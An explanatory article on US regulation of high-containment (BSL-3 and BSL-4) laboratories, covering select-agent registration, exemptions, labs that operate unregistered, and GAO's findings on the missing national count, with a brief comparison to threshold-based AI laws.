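# High-containment laboratories that no licensing regime counts or inspects, and what they suggest about small AI developers

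## What is a high-containment laboratory, and what rules govern it in the United States?

A high-containment laboratory is equipped for work with pathogens that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. It operates at biosafety level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4), the two strictest of four sets of practices, equipment and building features for handling infectious agents. Federal agencies, state health departments, universities and companies run such laboratories in the United States.

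Anyone who wants to keep anthrax bacteria must, with some exemptions, first register with the federal government, which inspects the premises and enters the holder's name and location in a national database. This duty does not apply to someone who builds a laboratory fit for anthrax but keeps no pathogen from the government's list in it. The government therefore knows which laboratories lawfully hold anthrax, but not how many are built to handle it. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that no federal agency knew the total. Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) raise a comparable question, because they place duties only on developers above a set threshold, such as an amount of computing power or revenue.

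### The four biosafety levels

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agencies for public health and for medical research, define the levels in a manual called *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). They first published it in 1984, and the sixth edition dates from 2020. Each level adds precautions to the one below it. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of US guidance with that of other G20 members, summarises them along these lines:

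| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Laboratory coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if a person inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | A biological safety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure) for any step that could produce splashes or aerosols |
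| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work in a cabinet; respirators where necessary |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread that may cause life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | Airtight laboratory with filtered exhaust air; full-body suits where necessary |

At BSL-3 and above, the building provides much of the protection. The BSL-3 features GAO listed in 2009 include air that flows into the laboratory and does not recirculate, self-closing double doors, and separation from the corridors. A BSL-4 laboratory needs its own building or an isolated zone, with dedicated air supply and decontamination systems. Researchers typically handle the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia at BSL-3, and the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses at BSL-4. A parallel set of animal biosafety levels covers work with infected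 animals.

A biosafety level describes the containment for a given task, so the same room can change level from one day to the next. GAO gave the example of anthrax, for which the manual recommends BSL-2 practices for diagnostic work and BSL-3 practices for riskier work such as aerosol challenges, in which researchers expose animals to airborne bacteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that the institution doing the work chooses the level, in consultation with the scientist who leads the project and after a risk assessment of the organism and the experiments.

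This makes laboratories hard to count. An owner can build to BSL-3 standards and operate at BSL-2 for years. The word "laboratory" may also mean a single room, a suite or a whole site. In 2009 CDC had two facilities with BSL-4 capacity, one with two separate BSL-4 laboratories and the other with four. Officials and experts told GAO that the total depended on how one phrased the question, and that the floor area of working BSL-4 space would be a more meaningful measure, though often nobody had that figure.

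### What brings each rule into force

Four main sets of federal rules and guidance bear on the safety of these laboratories, but none applies to a laboratory just because it is BSL-3 or BSL-4.

The strictest rules apply to anyone who has a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on a federal list of those that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The current regulation, *Registration and related security risk assessments* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), bars any person or institution from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. When officials decide whether to list a human pathogen, they must consider how it affects people exposed to it, how contagious it is, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. Owning a laboratory that could handle select agents does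 not by itself require registration. GAO noted that CDC might therefore not know of every BSL-4 laboratory.

The *NIH Guidelines* cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. An institution that receives any NIH funding for such research must follow the guidelines in all of it, including projects that NIH does not fund, and must set up an institutional biosafety committee to review the work. GAO found in 2009 that many companies with no NIH funding followed the guidelines voluntarily. Federal policy on experiments that could create more dangerous pandemic pathogens also depends on funding. The policy that GAO described in 2026 applied to federally funded research.

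Workplace-safety rules for high-containment laboratories depend on who employs the workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, regulates and inspects the safety of private-sector employees in these laboratories, and it also regulates the safety of federal employees. GAO reported in 2009 that OSHA had no statutory responsibility for state and local government employees, or for contractors' employees at contractor-run sites owned by the Department of Energy. The gap in coverage of state employees was wide because every state had at least one BSL-3 public health laboratory by then.

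The BMBL is advisory, or in GAO's words "not a regulatory requirement", but most US laboratories that write their own safety policies start from it. Parts of it can still bind a laboratory indirectly. Some agencies make adherence a condition of a grant, and federal inspectors have copied elements of the manual into the checklists they use at institutions with select agents. A laboratory with neither such a grant nor select agents can treat the manual as advice.

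The Congressional Research Service found in August 2024 that, apart from the select-agent rules, no general federal law on laboratory biosafety carried enforceable penalties, and that federal policies and guidance generally did not cover privately funded research. If a company uses its own money to work at BSL-3 on an unlisted pathogen, OSHA's rules protect its staff, but neither the select-agent rules nor the NIH Guidelines apply, and following the BMBL is voluntary.

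### How the select-agent rules grew

The select-agent rules began as a control on shipments. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. Under the first regulations, which took effect in April 1997, a laboratory had to register before it sent or received a listed agent, and it had to document the transfer. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not need to register.

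Congress tightened the rules on select agents after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of the same year made it a crime for certain "restricted persons", including people with some kinds of criminal record, to transport or receive select agents. It also made it a crime to possess any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended the registration requirement, which had covered only transfers, to possession and use. It gave the Department of Agriculture matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants, ordered a review of the select agent list every two years, and set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly held a select agent without registration.

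The Department of Health and Human Services put the new duties into an interim rule in December 2002, published in the Federal Register (2002), the government's journal of rules and notices. Holders had until 12 November 2003 to register fully. Congress had required registration for more activities, but it still based the system on a list of agents and did not pass a law regulating the laboratories themselves.

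### What a registered entity undergoes

CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the resulting scheme, the Federal Select Agent Program. It counts registered entities, each of which is an institution at one physical location and may have many laboratories.

An applicant names a responsible official and submits a form listing the agents it wants, the people who will have access to them, the work they will do and the rooms they will use. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then carries out a security risk assessment of those people, checking electronically for any record that makes someone a restricted person under the law. An approval lasts three years (in 2009 it lasted five). According to the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report, about 8,902 people held one at the end of that year. The FBI identified 18 people as restricted during 2024, most often because they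 were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. Four of them appealed, all unsuccessfully.

The entity must also write a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan, train its staff and keep records. Inspectors visit the site before the programme issues a certificate. Approval can take years; one of the seven new applications the programme approved in 2024 dated from 2019. After that, the entity must typically renew its registration every three years, with a full inspection each time, and inspectors may make other visits with or without notice. The entity needs prior approval to acquire an agent from elsewhere and to carry out restricted experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug where that could compromise control of the disease.

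The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. It aims to send the inspected entity a final report within 30 business days, according to its summary of report processing for 2025.

An entity must immediately report any theft, loss or release of an agent, where a release means an escape from containment or the exposure of a worker. In 2024 the programme received reports of nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts. It attributed most of the losses to record-keeping errors, and none of the releases led to illness. Unregistered clinical and diagnostic laboratories must also notify the programme if they find a select agent in a patient's sample. They must then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to an entity that may lawfully keep it.

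The programme can respond to a breach by suspending or revoking a registration, or by referring the case to investigators who can seek fines. In 2009, breaking CDC's rules carried fines of up to $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an institution, and a criminal conviction could bring five years in prison. In 2024, the programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one entity to the Department of Agriculture's investigators over its inventory and records.

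All of this is called registration, though in the narrow sense registration means only telling a regulator that a laboratory exists. Licensing means that the laboratory needs the regulator's permission to operate, and inspection means that officials check on site. An entity with select agents goes through all three, since its certificate of registration works as a licence. But a government can do one without the others. OSHA has the power to inspect private high-containment laboratories, yet its parent department told GAO in a 2007 survey that it did not know how many high-containment laboratories there were. A simple register of every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory, without requiring permission or inspections, would be a much lighter measure than the select-agent rules.

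### How many entities are registered

At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities. CDC led oversight of 193 and the Department of Agriculture of the other 37. Universities and colleges made up 36 per cent, state and local government bodies 29 per cent, companies 17 per cent, federal bodies 13 per cent and private non-profit organisations 5 per cent. The number of registered entities has fallen over a decade, although it rose by four in 2024. It was 247 in 2019. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew.

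The 230 entities are a poor guide to the number of high-containment laboratories, and not only because they exclude laboratories with no select agents. In 2024 the programme had approved 181 entities for work at BSL-3 and eight at BSL-4, and the two groups may overlap. At least 49 registered entities therefore had no approval for BSL-3 work. One entity can also have many laboratories. By GAO's count, the 242 entities with BSL-3 laboratories on CDC's part of the register had 1,362 such laboratories in 2008.

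The register is incomplete even as a list of who holds select agents. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an undated summary of a CDC notice, reports at least 100 cases since 2003 of select agents being found at facilities not registered to hold them. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that the government reliably knows who holds anthrax only when the holders know what they have and obey the law.

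The register also changes whenever the list does. A final rule in the Federal Register (2024) removed five pathogens from the list, effective 16 January 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, and these were the agents that entities registered most often with CDC in 2024. The count of 230 predates the change. An institution whose only select agents were *Brucella* species no longer needs to register, even if it continues the same work in the same laboratory.

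## Which laboratories may work without registering, and why?

A laboratory must register only if it possesses a select agent. A high-containment laboratory can therefore lawfully stay unregistered if it works only with other pathogens, keeps no dangerous pathogens, or has only what an exemption covers. Privately funded laboratories have the same duty to register, but most of the other federal rules that might bring an unregistered laboratory to an agency's attention do not apply to them.

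### Pathogens that need BSL-3 but are not on the list

An appendix to GAO's 2009 report lists seven pathogens, or groups of pathogens, that typically require BSL-3 and were not select agents at the time. Only one of them has since been added to the select agent list.

| Pathogen | Disease | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| SARS coronavirus | SARS | Listed since 2012 |
| Hantaviruses | Hantavirus pulmonary syndrome | Not listed; considered and left off in 2024 |
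| H2N2 and other older human influenza strains | Influenza | H2N2 not listed; raised in public comments in 2024 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* complex | Tuberculosis | Not listed |
| West Nile virus | Encephalitis | Not listed |
| *Chlamydia psittaci* | Psittacosis | Not listed |
| Lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus | Meningitis, encephalitis | Not listed |

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) addressed two of these omissions in its final rule in the Federal Register (2024). It declined to add four hantaviruses, partly because they rarely spread directly from person to person. When a member of the public asked why H2N2 influenza, which caused the 1957 pandemic, was not a select agent, HHS replied that it would keep assessing the list and made no change. The last four pathogens in the table do not appear in the official list, the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA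 Select Agents and Toxins* (2025). An unofficial copy of the regulation on the website CustomsMobile, checked for updates in February 2026, has no entry for West Nile virus either.

GAO listed eight more pathogens or groups of pathogens, including HIV and the agents of rabies and typhoid, that laboratories usually handle at BSL-2. Some may need BSL-3 for particular work, such as growing the organism on a large scale, but laboratories did not have to register to do that work.

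A pathogen can need BSL-3 and still be missing from the list because the two classifications have different purposes. A biosafety level describes how to protect workers and the surroundings during a given task, while the list is mainly a defence against terrorism. In 2024, for example, the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) removed African horse sickness virus from the list. One commenter objected that the virus kills many of the horses it infects and that no vaccine was available in the United States. APHIS agreed in its final rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), that the disease was life-threatening, but said the law also required it to consider whether anyone was likely to use the virus as a weapon. It thought this unlikely because the virus needs insects to carry it from one horse to another.

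### Laboratories that are empty or run at a lower level

CDC officials told GAO that many owners build or upgrade laboratories to BSL-3 standards in anticipation of future work, but intend to run them at BSL-2 for some time. Such owners have nothing to register. The officials acknowledged they did not know how many unregistered BSL-3 laboratories there were.

Public money paid for some of this spare capacity. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, funded 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities. Six were operating when GAO reported in 2009. GAO warned that such laboratories would have to compete for NIH research grants, and that it was unclear what would happen to them without that money.

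A laboratory can also leave the register. If it destroys its select agents or transfers them to another entity, it can withdraw its registration and keep its building, equipment and trained staff. The register would then show one fewer entity, although the country's capacity for BSL-3 work would not have changed.

### Why CDC thought it knew every BSL-4 laboratory

CDC was more confident about BSL-4 laboratories and believed it knew of every working one in the country. Its officials reasoned that these laboratories cost so much that nobody would build one except to work with select agents that require it, and anyone with those agents must register. The seven BSL-4 laboratories known in June 2009 fit this view, since all six entities that housed them had registered.

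GAO gave the example of a laboratory that Virginia's state laboratory service was preparing in Richmond to identify dangerous emerging diseases. Its staff could test the building with simulants, harmless stand-ins for a pathogen, and then do all their diagnostic work with chemical reagents, gene probes and perhaps inactivated agents as controls. If they never kept a live select agent, the state would have no legal duty to register the laboratory, and CDC might not know of it.

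GAO described a possibility and did not claim that the Richmond laboratory had avoided registration, nor did it identify any working BSL-4 laboratory that CDC had missed. CDC's count may well have been correct, but it rested on an assumption about why people build such laboratories. The Richmond case shows a weakness in that assumption, since a state may pay for a BSL-4 laboratory to prepare for an outbreak. GAO could name the Richmond laboratory because it was a public project. A private owner might attract less notice, though the cost argument is also stronger for private owners.

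### Exempt strains, small quantities and patient samples

Some laboratories may work without registering because the regulations exclude their material from the select agent rules. A 2008 summary by the University of Colorado Colorado Springs lists the main exclusions. The rules do not cover organisms that are no longer viable, toxins below a set amount, or agents in their natural environment, such as bacteria in soil that nobody has collected. Officials can also exclude a weakened strain if they decide that it poses no severe threat, and the programme's current *Select Agents and Toxins List* still allows this.

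Officials can adjust the exclusions without changing the names on the list. In its 2024 rule, HHS doubled the exempt amount for one group of toxins after the Department of Homeland Security modelled the effects of possible attacks. In 2012 HHS excluded the milder of the two main variants of monkeypox virus, but many tests cannot tell the variants apart. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, the programme advised laboratories to treat a positive sample as a select agent if they did not know its variant.

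Without the exemption for diagnostic laboratories that report a select agent and then destroy or transfer it, that advice could have forced ordinary clinics to register in the middle of an outbreak. One commenter wanted HHS to delist monkeypox virus altogether, to spare under-resourced health centres the burden. HHS replied in the Federal Register that the diagnostic exemption made this unnecessary.

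The exemption depends on the laboratory recognising and reporting what it has found. In September 2026 CDC and APHIS asked for comments on a standard form for reporting discoveries of unregistered select agents, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a summary on a training company's website.

### Privately funded research

A company with a select agent must register as a university must. The gap concerns companies that work with unlisted pathogens.

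For those pathogens, federal oversight of research depends largely on federal funding. A company with no NIH money does not have to follow the NIH Guidelines. Federal policy on experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic does not apply to such a company either. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that the policy then due to replace this one had the same limit.

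The report cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States takes place in the private sector. That figure includes research at lower biosafety levels and research by registered companies, so it doesn't measure how much high-containment work is unregistered. But it suggests that rules tied to federal grants miss more than a handful of unusual firms.

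Stricter conditions on grants could widen the gap in oversight. The Congressional Research Service warns that if Congress stopped funding the most dangerous experiments, or limited where scientists could do them, some researchers might move to private institutions outside federal oversight, or to other countries. An agency that learns of such work through grant applications might then never learn of it.

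Some federal rules still apply to a company that works with an unlisted pathogen. OSHA regulates employee safety, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates the manufacture of biological products, which sometimes requires high containment. The company may also need a permit to import the pathogen or, for some animal diseases, to move it within the country. Each rule covers one part of the company's activity, and none requires the company to declare that it has a BSL-3 laboratory.

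### What happens when the list changes

When HHS or the Department of Agriculture adds an agent to its list, laboratories that could previously work with it without registering must report that they have it. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) gave every institution with the SARS virus until 4 December 2012 to notify CDC. This allowed CDC to find out who had the virus, though it was no more dangerous than before.

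Once an agent is removed from the list, laboratories no longer have to register to work with it. The latest revision, in January 2025, removed the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a pathogen of maize and sugar cane. It also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group of select agents that officials consider most open to deliberate misuse, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

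The decision on *Brucella* had wide support. When CDC first asked for views in 2020, 325 of 335 comments favoured removing at least one of the species. Supporters argued that brucellosis rarely kills people or spreads between them, that antibiotics work against it, and that the rules were holding back research on vaccines for livestock and wildlife. APHIS received two objections in 2024. In one, the commenter claimed that more than 300 veterinary workers had been exposed in an incident abroad while vaccinating cattle, and that several had died. APHIS replied that treatment was widely available in the United States and deaths there were rare.

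APHIS wrote that delisting the bacteria "neither reduces nor affects the recommended biosafety level", which remains BSL-3 for laboratory work with *Brucella*. Registered institutions told HHS that they had no concerns about continuing to use BSL-3 practices. But they had to take the bacteria off their registrations. After that, the BSL-3 recommendation was only advice for any laboratory without a grant or other select agents that made it binding.

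APHIS said that CDC and NIH guidelines, along with its own permits for moving the bacteria, would keep oversight adequate. For a company without federal funding, only the permits are compulsory. They cover movement, so a laboratory that already has *Brucella* and never moves it may have no reason to apply for one. The first select-agent rules, in 1997, had the same weakness because they covered transfers but not possession.

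Delisting may also increase the number of laboratories that do this work. When APHIS (2024) announced the change, it expected that more institutions would be able to do research on the delisted agents. The fungus that causes valley fever left the list in 2012, and APHIS says scientists have studied it more since. If *Brucella* follows the same course, more laboratories will handle bacteria that call for BSL-3, and the programme will know of fewer of those laboratories.

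### Four laboratories compared

The following four imaginary laboratories all operate lawfully, unlike the ones investigators found in Reedley, California, and in Las Vegas. The table shows which rules would apply to each and who would know it exists.

| Laboratory | Select-agent rules | NIH Guidelines | OSHA | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University tuberculosis laboratory with NIH funds | No | Yes, for genetic work | Yes, if the university is private | NIH and the university |
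| Company working on tuberculosis with its own money | No | No | Yes | The company; perhaps OSHA |
| Private hospital that finds a select agent and passes it on | Reporting and transfer duties only | No | Yes | The Federal Select Agent Program, through the report |
| Empty new BSL-3 suite | No | No | Only once people work there | The owner, the builders and any public funder |

The university laboratory is the easiest to find, although the programme has no record of it. NIH has a record of the grant, and the institutional biosafety committee must review any experiments that genetically modify the bacteria. The NIH Guidelines do not cover work on unmodified bacteria, but many institutions voluntarily have their committees review other hazardous work, according to the Congressional Research Service.

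The company may have the same equipment and the same strain of tuberculosis. OSHA's rules cover its staff, but federal agencies may never learn that the laboratory exists unless OSHA inspects the company or the company needs a permit or approval for some other reason.

The programme learns of the hospital through a patient. Suppose that hospital staff identify anthrax in a blood sample, report it and send the sample to a registered laboratory. The programme then has a record of the finding and the transfer, but it does not add the hospital to the register or inspect its laboratory. Through 15 January 2025, the hospital would also have had to report a sample containing any of the three delisted *Brucella* species, but that requirement ended the next day. *Removal of Brucella from the Select Agent and Toxin list* (Shone, 2025) informed clinical laboratories in North Carolina of the change on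 the day it took effect. The hospital may still have to report the patient's illness to public health authorities, but that report is about the disease rather than the laboratory.

The empty suite has no agent to register and no research for NIH to oversee. If a federal agency paid for the building, that agency knows about the suite, but if a company paid, the owner, the contractors and local building officials may be the only ones who know. The owner could start work on tuberculosis immediately without telling the programme, but would have to register, be inspected and receive a certificate before working on anthrax.

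### The case for a narrow list

Supporters of the present design can argue that inspectors are scarce and should go where the danger is greatest. By GAO's figures, CDC's part of the programme had 25 inspectors for 415 registered BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 and 28 inspectors for 1,362 in 2008. That is a rise from about 17 laboratories per inspector to about 49, and the budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million over the same period. GAO found no evaluation of how this had affected the quality of oversight. If every tuberculosis laboratory had to meet the same requirements, inspectors would have less time for those that hold anthrax or Ebola virus.

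Listing an agent also hinders research. APHIS reported that while *Brucella* was on the list, the rules effectively prevented vaccine trials in which animals infect one another naturally. Few couriers would carry the bacteria, and shipping cost more than many laboratories could pay. In 2018, Congress told the Department of Agriculture to weigh the harm that listing an agent would do to research on the disease it causes.

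These are good reasons to limit inspections, background checks and security plans to a short list of agents, but weaker reasons for not knowing where the other laboratories are. An owner could report an address and a biosafety level without being inspected or stopping any experiments. The argument also assumes that the list ranks pathogens correctly. The ranking is based largely on their potential for deliberate misuse, and one based on the likely harm from an accident might look different. Both H2N2 influenza and the 1918 strain have caused pandemics, but only the reconstructed 1918 virus is a select agent.

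During the 2024 review, one commenter urged HHS to replace the list with a tiered programme based on risk, arguing that a list could not keep up with engineered or unknown agents. HHS replied in the Federal Register that it already took contagiousness into account and might consider more tiers at its next review. It added that the statute giving it authority required it to maintain a list. Requiring laboratories that hold nothing on that list to register would therefore probably need a new law.

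## What did the US Government Accountability Office find, and what came of it?

GAO has told Congress since 2007 that no federal agency knows how many high-containment laboratories the United States has. In 2009 it recommended that the White House make one body responsible for working out how much capacity the country had, how much it needed and what combined risks the laboratories posed. The White House refused, and GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. It argued for the idea again in 2023 and reported in January 2026 that the government still had not acted.

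### The 2007 survey of federal agencies

In October 2007 GAO's chief technologist presented preliminary findings to a House subcommittee. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007) reported that GAO had asked 12 federal departments and agencies whether they had a mission to track all BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the country, and whether they knew how many there were. All 12 answered no to both. They included HHS and the Department of Agriculture, which run the select-agent register, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, which have high-containment laboratories of their own.

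HHS and the Department of Agriculture knew only which laboratories had registered, and the State Department listed some laboratories under the treaty that bans biological weapons. Several agencies told GAO they needed to know more. For its forensic work, the FBI wanted the number and location of all the laboratories. Some intelligence agencies wanted to know about a subset of them, because terrorists might misuse those laboratories' capabilities.

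No agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk either. The select-agent rules required each registered institution to assess only its own laboratories. Officials described the oversight as fragmented and reliant on self-policing.

Departments usually know their own duties, so the survey is strong evidence that none of the 12 had this one. It is also good evidence that no official total existed, because the two departments most likely to have one both answered.

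Rhodes could give figures only for registered BSL-3 laboratories. There were 1,356, of which 1,042 had registered with CDC and 314 with the Department of Agriculture. About two-thirds were outside the federal government. GAO searched public sources and counted 15 BSL-4 laboratories, including some still under construction or planned, up from five before 2001. In 2009 GAO counted seven working BSL-4 laboratories and expected 13 once current projects were finished.

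Even these short lists did not fully agree. Both listed three BSL-4 laboratories as having opened between 1990 and 2000, but the 2007 list included a small one at NIH in Bethesda, Maryland, and the 2009 list had one in Galveston, Texas, instead.

### How fast the register grew

For its 2009 report, GAO added interviews, site visits and a review by outside experts to the agency survey. It traced the expansion to the anthrax letters of 2001, after which several agencies, each considering its own requirements, paid for new laboratories in separate budget cycles. More than seven years later, GAO could not find any government-wide projection of how many laboratories the country would need.

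The report also contained the best evidence for the claim of rapid growth. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC rose from 415 at 150 entities to 1,362 at 242. Universities accounted for the largest share of the increase, going from 120 laboratories to 474, while companies went from 19 to 73.

GAO acknowledged in 2013 that it was using registered laboratories to estimate the trend for all high-containment laboratories, because no reliable source gave the total number. This would be reasonable if registered laboratories were a steady share of the total, but there are several reasons to doubt that they were in these years.

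The main caveat is timing. Holders of select agents had until November 2003 to register fully, so GAO's series starts just after the new system came into force. About 70 per cent of the increase came in the first two years, as the count rose from 415 to 782 and then to 1,086. Some of these laboratories may have existed in 2004 but registered later. If, for illustration, 500 of them had, the true growth by 2008 would have been from 915 to 1,362, or about 1.5-fold. Between 2006, when the system had had time to settle, and 2008, the registered count rose by 25 per cent.

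Entities could also count either a room or a whole suite as one laboratory. By GAO's figures, entities on CDC's part of the register averaged 2.8 BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 and 5.6 in 2008. The increase may reflect new construction, but it would also occur if entities had started listing existing rooms separately.

A 2008 rule change caused a smaller distortion by moving eight entities from the Department of Agriculture's part of the register to CDC's. Combining the two parts avoids this problem. The table compares several measures of growth, all calculated from GAO's figures.

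| Measure | 2004 | 2008 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC | 415 | 1,362 | 3.3-fold |
| BSL-3 laboratories registered with either agency | 705 | 1,643 | 2.3-fold |
| Entities with BSL-3 laboratories, either agency | 191 | 279 | 1.5-fold |
| People approved to work with select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 | 1.2-fold |

The number of approved people grew far more slowly than the number of laboratories. This could mean that much of the growth in laboratories existed only in records, that new laboratories had few staff, or that the same people worked in more rooms.

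Other evidence shows that some of the growth was real. GAO cited a survey by the Association of Public Health Laboratories in which the number of BSL-3 laboratories in state public health systems rose from 71 in 2002 to 139 in 2003. This count did not depend on federal registration, and the states had received new money to build. The Department of Agriculture's part of the register also grew only from 290 to 303 laboratories between 2004 and 2007. If late registration explained all of CDC's increase, one might expect a similar jump in the Department of Agriculture's count.

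The number of high-containment laboratories therefore almost certainly rose after 2001, but the tripling on CDC's register probably overstates the increase. The figures also provide little information about unregistered laboratories. A number of the biosafety officers and similar contacts GAO surveyed in 2007 said they had unregistered high-containment laboratories.

GAO's figures leave it unclear whether the number of registered high-containment laboratories rose or fell between 2008 and 2010. In 2013 GAO reported an increase from 1,362 to 1,495 and said both figures covered BSL-3 and BSL-4. In the 2009 report, however, 1,362 was the number of BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC alone. If the 2010 figure also comes only from CDC, the number rose by at most about 10 per cent. If it covers both agencies, the comparable number for 2008 is at least 1,643, and the total fell.

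### The recommendation for a single responsible body

In 2009, GAO addressed its main recommendation to the National Security Advisor. It wanted a single body to regularly evaluate high-containment laboratories across the whole government. The body would determine how many laboratories the country needed, where and for what purpose, and compare this with existing capacity. It would also assess the combined risks of the expansion and the type of oversight needed.

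The same body would develop national standards for designing, building, running and maintaining the laboratories. GAO illustrated the need for standards with a power failure at CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. Construction workers on a neighbouring site had cut a buried grounding cable, and CDC's managers had not noticed. Local building codes did not require anyone to monitor the cable, and no building code existed specifically for high-containment laboratories.

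A national assessment might have led the government to build more BSL-4 laboratories able to house large animals, and fewer laboratories of other kinds. In 2013 GAO pointed to a National Academy of Sciences report that had found a critical need for such a laboratory. GAO did not propose that laboratories be licensed.

Some scientists still saw the proposal as a step towards more regulation. Peter Palese, a virologist at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, told The Scientist, a life-sciences magazine, that restrictions were already driving good researchers away. He argued that stricter rules would not prevent accidents or stop a scientist who intended harm. "We are oversighted enough," he said. His objection is weaker against counting laboratories than against adding rules, but GAO's proposal could have led to both, since the new body would also consider what oversight was needed.

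The White House did not comment on the draft report. A representative of the National Security Staff, which supported the National Security Advisor, later told GAO that the staff had considered the idea and decided that spending resources on it was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". When GAO asked what criteria had led to that decision, the staff did not explain and suggested that GAO direct further questions to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

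OSTP was more willing to discuss the recommendation. It first took it to mean creating a new organisation to carry out the evaluations. GAO replied that the body could simply coordinate the work of others. OSTP still objected that assessing all high-containment laboratories would be unnecessarily broad and cumbersome. It preferred periodic reviews of the research the country needed to defend against biological threats, including whether there were enough laboratories to do it.

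In February 2013 GAO redirected its recommendations to OSTP in a weaker form, asking it to ensure that such reviews took place and to "examine the need" for national standards. OSTP agreed to both. Neither recommendation required anyone to count the country's laboratories or assess their combined risk.

GAO lists both of these recommendations as "Closed – Implemented", based on what OSTP told it in May 2013. OSTP pointed to a committee set up in July 2011 to coordinate biodefence research and a working group set up in May 2012 to consider laboratory safety. Both bodies already existed when GAO made the recommendations. OSTP also said that many of its reviews discussed whether laboratories and other resources were adequate.

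GAO lists the original recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented", explaining that the National Security Staff disagreed and provided few comments when the White House finally responded in 2012.

These labels are only a rough guide to what changed. For example, GAO also marked as implemented a 2009 recommendation that HHS improve its control of pathogen inventories, but GAO's explanation describes a revised definition of exposure and an anonymous hotline. The decision not to create the single body is clearer, because GAO has described it the same way in every later report.

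### Did more laboratories mean more risk?

GAO and OSTP also disagreed about whether the expansion had increased the risk to the country. GAO argued that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so adding laboratories makes an accident somewhere more likely, even if each one is very safe. It based this on probability theory and made no claim about the size of the increase. According to GAO's summary of its comments, OSTP denied both that there had been an expansion and that the overall risk had risen.

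GAO's reasoning can be put in a formula. Suppose that each of *n* laboratories has the same chance *p* of an accident in a given year, and that an accident at one does not affect the chance at another. The chance that one laboratory gets through the year without an accident is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance of an accident at any one laboratory in a year, were 1 in 10,000, an imaginary value. The chance of at least one accident in a year would then be about 4.1 per cent across the 415 laboratories registered with CDC in 2004, and about 12.7 per cent across the 1,362 registered in 2008.

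To bring the chance back to 4.1 per cent, the risk at each of the 1,362 laboratories would have to fall 3.3-fold, to about 1 in 33,000. If only the 947 new laboratories became safer, they would need to have no risk at all, because the original 415, at 1 in 10,000 each, already produce a 4.1 per cent chance.

Both sides could be right, because they may have been making different comparisons. GAO's argument shows that the country faces more risk with the added laboratories than without them. But the risk may not have risen between 2004 and 2008, because the older laboratories may have become safer. Some new laboratories also replaced old ones. The Army, for instance, was planning a new BSL-4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland to replace its existing one.

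GAO did not estimate the risk at a typical laboratory, so its findings don't settle whether safety improved enough to cancel the growth. According to Rhodes, experts had told GAO by 2007 that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. If they were right, the average risk per laboratory may have risen during the expansion, which counts against OSTP's position.

The calculation also depends heavily on what counts as a laboratory. If an institution lists one suite as five separate rooms, the formula gives it five times the risk, although nothing in the building has changed. The formula also counts an empty laboratory the same as a busy one, but risk may depend more on how much dangerous work people do than on how many rooms they have. If risk rose in proportion to the number of people approved to work with select agents, it would have increased by about a quarter between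 2004 and 2008, and a modest improvement in safety could have cancelled that increase.

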